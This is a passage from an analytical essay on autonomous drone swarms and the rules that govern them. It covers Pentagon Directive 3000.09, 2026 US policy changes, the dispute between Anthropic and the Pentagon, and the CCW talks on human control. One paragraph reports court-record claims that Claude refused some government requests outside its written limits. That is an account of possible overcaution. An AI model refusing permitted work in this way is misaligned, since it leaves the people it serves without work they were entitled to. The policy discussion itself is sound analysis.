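Kallenborn classifies only armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, based on a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn argues that swarms can do comparable harm, because a force can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold for harm, but that they don't kill in a distinctive way, as disease and radiation do. The moral comparison depends on who selects the targets. Kallenborn considers a swarm like any other long-range weapon if people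 select them, but argued in 2020 that drones can't distinguish civilians from fighters well enough to do so themselves.

Labeling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction could bring them under the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which forbid states to station such weapons in certain places but don't define the term. Governments may also be more willing to intervene in a war when one side uses such weapons.

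The test of harm seems too easy to pass, because enough artillery shells can also destroy a city, and hardly anyone calls a shell a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's moral test depends on the state of technology and on the place. He accepts that better software could take swarms out of the category, and that warships on the open sea are easier to identify than fighters on land. Yet an autonomous swarm that attacks only warships would still be labelled a weapon of mass destruction. The label fits Russell's swarm of tiny anti-personnel drones much better than it fits autonomous swarms in general.

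By Kallenborn's own account, swarms also differ from the older weapons in the defences available against them. Bard College's Drone Center counted 537 products for stopping aerial drones, and even nets can work against small ones, whereas almost nothing protects people from a nuclear explosion nearby. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be most effective against infantry and civilians, who rarely have such defences, and least suitable for secret assassinations, because people would notice the swarm coming.

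### Easier wars, accidental wars and armed groups

Leaders may use force more readily if none of their own people will die. Kreps writes that unpiloted aircraft were popular in American domestic politics partly because no enemy could shoot down their pilots, and the United States used them often in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. This gives the objection some support, but it doesn't show that the United States would have used less force without them. The objection also applies mainly to countries that have a choice about fighting, and less to Ukraine, which did not start using drones to make war politically convenient.

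Fast systems could also start a fight nobody wanted. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed coast with armed swarms, each programmed to return fire. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots. The other swarm fires back within seconds, and the first swarm returns fire. By the time an officer looks at a screen, both sides have lost drones and each has a recording of the other's attack. Russell mentions automated retaliation after a false alarm as a common objection, and adds that military planners already take it seriously. Kallenborn worries that a swarm could stray into a neutral country and draw it into the war.

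One reply is that nobody dies when the enemy shoots down a $400 drone, so the commander can order the others to hold their fire until someone has found out what happened. Kallenborn doubted that robots would be much more patient than soldiers, because robots are valuable equipment, but that is less true of a $400 drone. However, a swarm that waits may lose the exchange of fire, and armies buy swarms partly for their speed.

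Kallenborn also thinks swarms could help a state control escalation, because it could send a few drones as a warning and hold the rest back. Russell sees this ability to increase an attack gradually as a danger. Both can be right, because small steps help if a person decides on each one but are dangerous if each side's software is reacting to the other's.

Armed groups already use drones. Kreps cites a study that found 440 armed-drone attacks by such groups, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa and almost all between August 2016 and March 2020. Kallenborn reports that 13 drones made of plywood and tape attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. The drones did not need to be a swarm in the strict sense to reach the bases, though Russia said it stopped them all.

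Autonomy would let an armed group launch more drones than it has pilots. In 2020 Kallenborn could find no commercial software for true swarms and thought armed groups would have trouble writing their own. Kreps considers bans impractical because AI is widespread and armed groups don't join treaties, and would rather have manufacturers program limits on where drones can fly. A skilled group could probably remove those limits. A ban on states might still reduce the supply to armed groups, since Kreps notes that groups seeking military AI have to steal it or get it from one of the main producers.

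### Which objections remain if people choose the targets

Some of these objections apply to any large swarm, even if a person selects every target. Others depend on the drones making that choice.

| Objection | If a person selects every target | If the drones select targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing needs few willing people | Much weaker | Applies fully |
| Swarms are weapons of mass destruction | Does not apply, on Kallenborn's account | Applies best to swarms that hunt people |
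| Leaders resort to force more easily | Applies | Applies |
| Fast systems escalate by accident | Weaker if the person has time to check | Applies fully |
| Armed groups acquire them | Applies already | Adds attacks larger than the group could pilot |

The argument in the first row is partly arithmetic. If a person must look at each target for 15 seconds, a million targets take about 4,200 hours, or more than 500 people working an eight-hour shift. A government that wanted a massacre would have to find that many people and trust them to take part. At three seconds per target, it would need only about a hundred. A rule that a person must select each target therefore limits the scale of killing as well as the number of mistakes, but it loses most of its effect on scale if selection turns into hurried approval.

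### Whether rules could allow only defensive autonomy

The case for autonomy is strongest in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring such approval during a saturation attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. This seems right when dozens of drones are minutes from a city.

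A missile interceptor searches the sky for a fast, uncrewed object. A mistake usually wastes an interceptor, although wreckage can fall on people, and Patriot batteries hit crewed aircraft in 2003. A swarm sent into a town searches for longer, among people and vehicles that a target profile may not distinguish. Delay is also less harmful for the swarm than for the interceptor, because it usually means that a target gets away.

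The same drone can be used for defence or attack. Ukraine's first interceptors were adapted from the small piloted drones that soldiers fly into vehicles, according to Defence24. If an interceptor has a camera and a suitable warhead, a crew could turn it back into an attack drone by loading a target profile for lorries instead of Shahed drones. A rule that allowed defensive drones and banned offensive ones would therefore be very hard to apply to the hardware.

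A rule based on purpose has a different problem, which is that whether a weapon is used for attack or defence does not determine whom it endangers. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, which Kallenborn describes as self-targeting, defends the border with North Korea, but its targets are people. An attack on warships far out at sea is offensive but puts few civilians at risk. Armies also tend to describe their own attacks as defence, and some would describe a strike on the crews who launch enemy drones that way.

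A better rule would limit which targets the software may select, and where. A state could let it select uncrewed objects in the air above its own territory but forbid it to select people, or vehicles and buildings that may have people inside. Russell makes a similar distinction, excluding missile defences from the proposed ban because they target missiles. Kallenborn also considers a restriction to anti-drone warfare, and warns that software would have to distinguish crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. This is easier than distinguishing combatants from civilians, but it is not trivial.

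Such a rule would not make autonomy purely protective. *Swords and Shields* points out that militaries are developing swarms to destroy air defences, and that AI can also improve those defences. A country with excellent defences may feel freer to attack its neighbours with ordinary weapons.

The rule would also be hard to verify, because an interceptor's target profile could be changed after an inspection. It could still work as a rule of conduct. The law forbids soldiers to shoot prisoners without banning rifles, and courts look at what the soldier did. To judge a drone attack, they would need the software and the records of the attack, which an army could be required to keep.

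Russell describes a compromise that inspectors could check more easily, by weighing drones. In 2019, a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met in Boston and considered a ban on those below a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The ban would rule out a million tiny weapons in a container but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks.

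Russell finds this better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would mean conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. It would also do nothing about a drone the size of a model plane that searches a city for propane tanks.

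## What armed forces and AI companies allow

The US Department of Defense already treats some defensive autonomy more leniently than attack. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon. It sets standards for design and testing and requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops use them.

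US policy does not always require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* corrects a related claim, that the policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the 2023 version came out, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

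### How the directive sorts weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, decide when to fire and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The chair of the Geneva talks interpreted the phrase "specific group of targets" in much the same way in September 2026.

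The directive also counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on only after launch. Their crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen targets. The missile can't distinguish the chosen tank from another one, so its classification depends partly on how the crew uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

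### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires the people who order or carry out an attack to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive never defines "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up this and other ambiguities. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant. American officials have explained that judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who picks the valley, the hour and the type of target might therefore exercise enough judgment without seeing any of the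 vehicles the drones later hit.

One of the more concrete supporting rules requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for more instructions. The 40 drones hunting howitzers in a square of farmland would have to stop searching after their 30 minutes. But the directive sets no maximum, so it would also allow a six-hour search if the commander intended one.

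The directive also requires the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, show which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Its glossary lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, beside jamming and coding errors. Pentagon policy therefore treated human-machine interaction as a matter of safety three years before Michael Dodd linked it to lethality.

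### Senior review and its exemptions

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. For the second approval, they also need results from realistic tests, a completed legal review and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

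Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or mass attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

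The exempt autonomous weapons may select only materiel as targets, not people. This is close to limiting machines to uncrewed objects, but looser, because materiel appears to include crewed aircraft like the two that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Exempt weapons still need tests and a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Experiments can also fall outside the review, because fielding excludes tests and exercises, and formal development begins only after engineers have finished a preliminary design. The Pentagon could therefore in principle try out a swarm that picks its own targets before any of the senior officials had reviewed it.

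Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

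### The directive applied to a voice-commanded swarm

The same drones can fall into different classes depending on what the operator can order them to do. The table applies the 2023 text to some possible versions of a swarm, each of which can carry out only the kind of order shown.

| Order | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| "Follow that ship" (unarmed drones) | Outside the directive | No |
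| "Hit those three tanks" (marked by the operator) | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Sink either of those two boats if it crosses Line Bravo" | Semi-autonomous | No |
| "Sink any armed boat that crosses Line Bravo" | Autonomous | Yes |
| "Destroy every tank in this valley" | Autonomous | Yes |
| "Shoot down any drone that attacks this base" (the operator can stop it) | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| "Shoot down any drone that attacks this base" (nobody can stop it) | Autonomous | Yes |
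| "Jam every radar in this valley" | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

The directive covers weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, so a swarm that can carry out both the order about three tanks and the one about every tank in the valley needs review, even if its unit never gives the second order. This complicates voice control. A reviewer can check every button on a control panel, but an orchestrator that accepts ordinary speech might turn a semi-autonomous swarm into an autonomous one when the operator says "any" instead of "those". To avoid the review, a developer would have to make the software reject such orders, and preferably leave the target-hunting software off the drones as well.

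Even an order that sounds specific can leave target selection to software. If an operator says "hit the tanks by the bridge" and there are two bridges, the orchestrator has to determine which tanks the operator meant. The operator still selects the targets if the orchestrator highlights the vehicles and waits for confirmation, but it is hard to argue that a person selected them if the orchestrator sends the drones immediately.

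A swarm may also combine drones that would be semi-autonomous on their own. For example, one maker's scout only reports vehicles and another maker's attack drone only goes where it is sent, but the orchestrator, the software connecting them, may choose the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That seems right for an orchestrator, since reviewing each drone separately would miss the software that may choose the targets.

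### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents that help with battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. In June the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised that the network would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

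The Pentagon went further in a revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as those "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but contains no guidelines for resolving them.

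Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe what the department was doing, but it isn't a rule, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons would let officials approve an autonomous swarm soon afterward. The statement also depends on which decisions the department considers critical.

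President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the department allows. The memorandum calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A swarm might meet that definition if its operator could notice a first wrong strike and prevent a second.

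Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon in a letter how the rewrite would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an allied country might withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace after an accident, which gives an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse such risks.

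Written policy also depends on the department's efforts to follow it. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is tiny, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo rather than the directive, but the directive also depends on monitoring after a weapon enters service.

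### What Congress might require

Congress could write parts of the directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from changing them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a framework in its draft of the annual defence policy bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its operation. The weapon would need a fail-safe for returning to manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

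The records would make it much easier to find out whether an operator or a drone had chosen a target. The requirement for intervention could be more restrictive, since nobody can intervene in a swarm whose link the enemy has jammed. A timer that ends the attack might count as a method of termination. If it didn't, the law would rule out swarms that the 2023 directive lets officials approve.

Liang writes that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves it more discretion.

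Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so the framework was not yet law. Its prospects may have improved since the summer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Jack Reed, who introduced the bill on which the Senate text is based, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January.

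The Pentagon is organising its new Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. A memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January to send the president its choice of commander, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the planners want. The Senate draft would create a similar command but with narrower authority to buy equipment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

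### Britain and Ukraine

British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The Ministry of Defence's published 2022 policy calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As worded, this does not require a person to choose every target, so Britain might be able to loosen its practice a good deal without changing the policy.

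The official's argument is also incomplete. If an adversary doesn't care about human control, that is a reason to worry about losing to faster weapons. But some attacks don't depend on speed, and requiring human control in those is only a small disadvantage.

The Ukrainian defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. As a rule for choosing targets, this is weaker than the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot hasn't selected, either individually or as part of a specific group, would fit the ministry's statement but count as autonomous under the American directive.

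### The companies' terms

An army that wants a language model in its orchestrator must also accept the model developer's terms or get them changed. According to Liang, Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that suppliers must let the Pentagon put their AI models to "any lawful use".

Anthropic bars the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to remove these two limits. In a statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them.

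Other companies have fewer restrictions. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024. When it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of its models that same month.

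OpenAI's clause sounds similar to Anthropic's limit, but its effect depends on what the law and the department already require. Since the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to select each target, a swarm that had passed senior review might not breach the clause.

The boundary of Anthropic's limit is also unclear, because the directive doesn't define "fully autonomous." In its bid for the orchestrator contest, the company reportedly relied on a human's ability to monitor and stop the system. The Pentagon still considers a weapon autonomous if it selects its own targets under that kind of supervision. This difference didn't affect Anthropic's proposal, which left out targeting, but it would matter in a contract for the weapon itself.

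### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted it from certain military contracts. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two laws in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

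In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. The law in the case narrowly defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and had kept working closely with Anthropic while calling it a threat, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, explains that the law the court applied covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever their motives. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, concluding that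 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for publicly advocating AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out under one law, while its designation of Anthropic under the other remained unlawful. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that Anthropic was considering its next step. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable or whether Claude is reliable enough for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the two sides may have been arguing about a use that didn't exist yet.

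### Whether a supplier should limit lawful use

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide whether a lawful use of force is wise, because they can be held accountable for the decision. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but neither voters nor soldiers can dismiss the head of an AI company. NSPM-11 accordingly places responsibility for AI on commanders and the heads of agencies.

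Unexpected refusals are also a practical worry. According to the appeals court's record, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. None of these requests obviously involved surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. A commander could plan around two written limits, but not around other refusals that might come in the middle of an operation.

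Anthropic's side can reply that "lawful" is a low standard. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes the directive that governs its own. A company that agrees to any lawful use is therefore also agreeing to whatever the department permits if it later rewrites that directive. The company may also know more than its customer about how the model fails. Most people would want a manufacturer to refuse to sell brakes for a forty-tonne lorry if it believed they wouldn't hold, even if the sale were legal.

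A supplier's refusal protects civilians only if the army can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. A ban on putting Claude into weapons would not have stopped the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which used a cheap computer module and much simpler software. Such bans matter more for orchestrators and planning tools, where large language models are useful, though several competitors are willing to sell models for those uses.

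Both sides tend to confuse a contractual limit on using a model with the power to switch it off. If both parties know about a limit before they sign, the Pentagon can buy another product for the excluded task, and no operation depends on the supplier's goodwill. A supplier that could disable a model remotely would be much more dangerous, since it might cut off an operator who was trying to recall a swarm. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to disable or alter it without the government's approval. That is sensible for software already in the field, but it doesn't follow that every company must sell its models for every lawful purpose.

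The memorandum nevertheless requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with its policies. Waivers can last at most a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, write that many see the requirement as a response to the Anthropic dispute. If agencies apply it to limits written openly into a contract, a company that doubts its model can safely select targets will have to choose between keeping quiet and losing its government business. The Pentagon will then be less likely to hear about those doubts.

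## What states have agreed among themselves about human control

A treaty is harder to change than a Pentagon directive or an AI company's terms, and it can bind both sides in a war. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but in September 2026 the states in the Geneva talks agreed on a report about them, including the role people must play in their use. In November they gave themselves until 2028 to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

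### How 128 states decide

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews explains. States could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but it would bind only those that joined it.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has to adopt its reports by consensus, a rule set out in a 2018 United Nations document. Consensus means that no state formally objects, even if some dislike the text. Any of the 128 parties can therefore block a report, and a state can often get a sentence removed by making clear that it will object.

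Under one paragraph of the December 2025 draft, states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on 3 September 2026 that some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He deleted the paragraph. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the report over it.

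Consensus also has an advantage, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not block the final report and can't easily dismiss it as the work of countries that don't build such weapons.

### The December 2025 draft

The central sentence of the GGE on LAWS draft was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure this through measures that included:

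- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself
- a guarantee that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the attack
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
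- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

Other paragraphs called for realistic tests, training, measures to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and understandable human-machine interfaces. The interfaces were meant to promote accountability and reduce unintended attacks, not to make the weapons more lethal.

None of the limits was numerical. A force could let its drones operate for half an hour or a week, as long as those responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The ICRC pointed this out on 1 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and argued that such general measures were already a minimum that states should not treat as optional.

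The draft's firmest rule, separate from these measures, prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

### What the September report kept and dropped

The text went through at least three more drafts, which the UN's disarmament office dates to 5 June, 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The group agreed in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock.

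The following week, In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting, and other delegations said what they thought it lacked. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The table combines the delegations' remarks with an account by Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
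|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Explicit ban on use | No explicit ban |
| Significant changes to the mission | Only with human intervention | Requirement dropped |
| Legal review after significant modifications | Recommended | Dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Dropped |
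| Bias | Reduce it | Kept |
| Responsibility | Stays with people | Kept |

The explicit ban restated existing law, which still applies without it. But critics of a state's unpredictable swarm can no longer quote a ban that that state accepted.

The July draft had also required the weapons' functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil complained that the final report had lost most of these terms, which it said all earlier versions contained, but the December draft does not use them. One reason for the deletion was legal caution. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not see the words as agreed terms with a shared meaning. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation said the terms had separate technical meanings and that what mattered was whether a system was predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

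The requirement that humans approve mission changes seems to have disappeared very late. On the last afternoon, Turkey was still stating for the record how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters. China had worried that such a rule could require constant human control, and Israel had worried that it would prevent lawful changes within limits people had already set. Belgium, by contrast, feared that anyone could give the approval, even an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted it to come from a person operating the system.

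It is less clear how much remains of the limits on targets, time and area. The chair's proposal of 1 September kept all three but dropped the limit on the number of engagements, which Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted restored. Norway said afterwards that the final report lists only some of the measures needed for human control. The ICRC was harsher, saying that the report mostly restates general principles when weapon developers and users need specific guidance.

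Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. It also reports that they narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. In den Bosch and Brazil used a slightly broader phrase that the United States had proposed, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could also cover arms-control treaties.

### Control, judgment and who exercises them

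Delegations argued for much of 1 September about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the old phrase "human" describes both nouns, while in the new one it clearly describes only "judgment". Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" linked to both words.

Britain preferred the new word order because human control is only one kind of control an army may need. Israel thought the old phrase suggested that someone must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. In 2025 the United States had objected that the combined term was new and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

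In den Bosch tried to reassure both sides with a sentence saying that humans exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Sri Lanka called "indirectly" a loophole because it could reduce control to programming the weapon before the mission.

According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on 4 September that it understood the references to control and human judgment to create no new legal standard and not to require "constant direct human control". This is one state's reading and not part of the report. Others share its view on constant control, including Norway and the ICRC, which both want much stricter rules than Turkey does but accept that the law does not require direct control at every moment.

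States disagree about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's proposal of 1 September, people could exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use of the weapon will be lawful. Pakistan feared that a prediction made in good faith would meet this requirement, whatever the weapon did next. Norway pointed out that the law requires constant care, so somebody may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation.

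Singapore replied that this is impossible in air defence, where an incoming threat may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that nobody has to be able to intervene constantly, but if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

Norway's version seems the most sensible. Its demands on an interceptor crew are reasonable, but it would have constrained the commander whose 40 drones were hunting howitzers when ambulances drove into the area. Without a working link, that commander should have limited the flight to a period when no new judgment was likely to be needed, which might have been five minutes instead of thirty.

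The words "context-appropriate" raise a similar problem. In the September drafts, the chair moved the idea into a separate paragraph on factors to consider, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The United Arab Emirates argued that no single model of control suits every situation. Sri Lanka replied that armies could invoke the context to lower their standards in a fast-moving war. Defending a warship against missiles does require a different kind of control from using a swarm over a town, but the text does little to stop an army from applying the warship's standard to the swarm.

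Neither "must" nor "should" creates a legal duty in a report that isn't a treaty, although "must" normally expresses a duty and "should" a recommendation. Turkey recorded that each "must" reflects only obligations a state already has, which in its case exclude those under Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined.

The same argument arose over the list of control measures. Canada, Australia and Israel saw it as a set of examples, while Egypt and the ICRC considered every measure necessary. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the delegations move on, but it leaves unclear whether a commander should set a time limit.

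### Why states want different rules

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states that support negotiations on binding rules. They include 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. Austria argues that without common rules, countries will develop so many interpretations that they undermine existing law. Mexico thinks law and politics have to move as fast as the technology.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people. The second prohibition would include any that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, a phrase that also appears in the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

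The ICRC gives the reasons for the second ban in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that criminals and terrorists may get hold of them, and that police forces might use them if armies develop them, although human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort.

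Another reason the working paper gives for letting software attack only objects that are military by nature is that other objects can change status before the strike. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to civilian use by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military object. This difference matters most for a swarm that nobody can update after launch.

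The United States opposes a binding treaty and argues that existing law is sufficient, but in September its delegation described three things as always necessary in an attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It wanted stronger wording than the chair's in one place, on the grounds that the law requires more than that someone "can" limit the effects. But it wanted duties to deactivate a weapon or cancel an attack to apply only "to the extent feasible", an expression that already appears in CCW rules on mines.

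Russia also says that human control is important, but holds that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and believes these weapons can reduce harm. An agreement that control is necessary has little practical effect if every state chooses its own form of control.

China called human control a core element and was willing to return to "human judgment and control", which puts it closer to Pakistan than to the United States on that point. But it wanted to delete the limits on duration, area and scale and keep only the one on types of targets, arguing that different battles call for different measures. It also considered "responsible" a subjective word and legal obligations an internal affair. China supports developing rules within the CCW, as long as any new mandate is acceptable to everyone.

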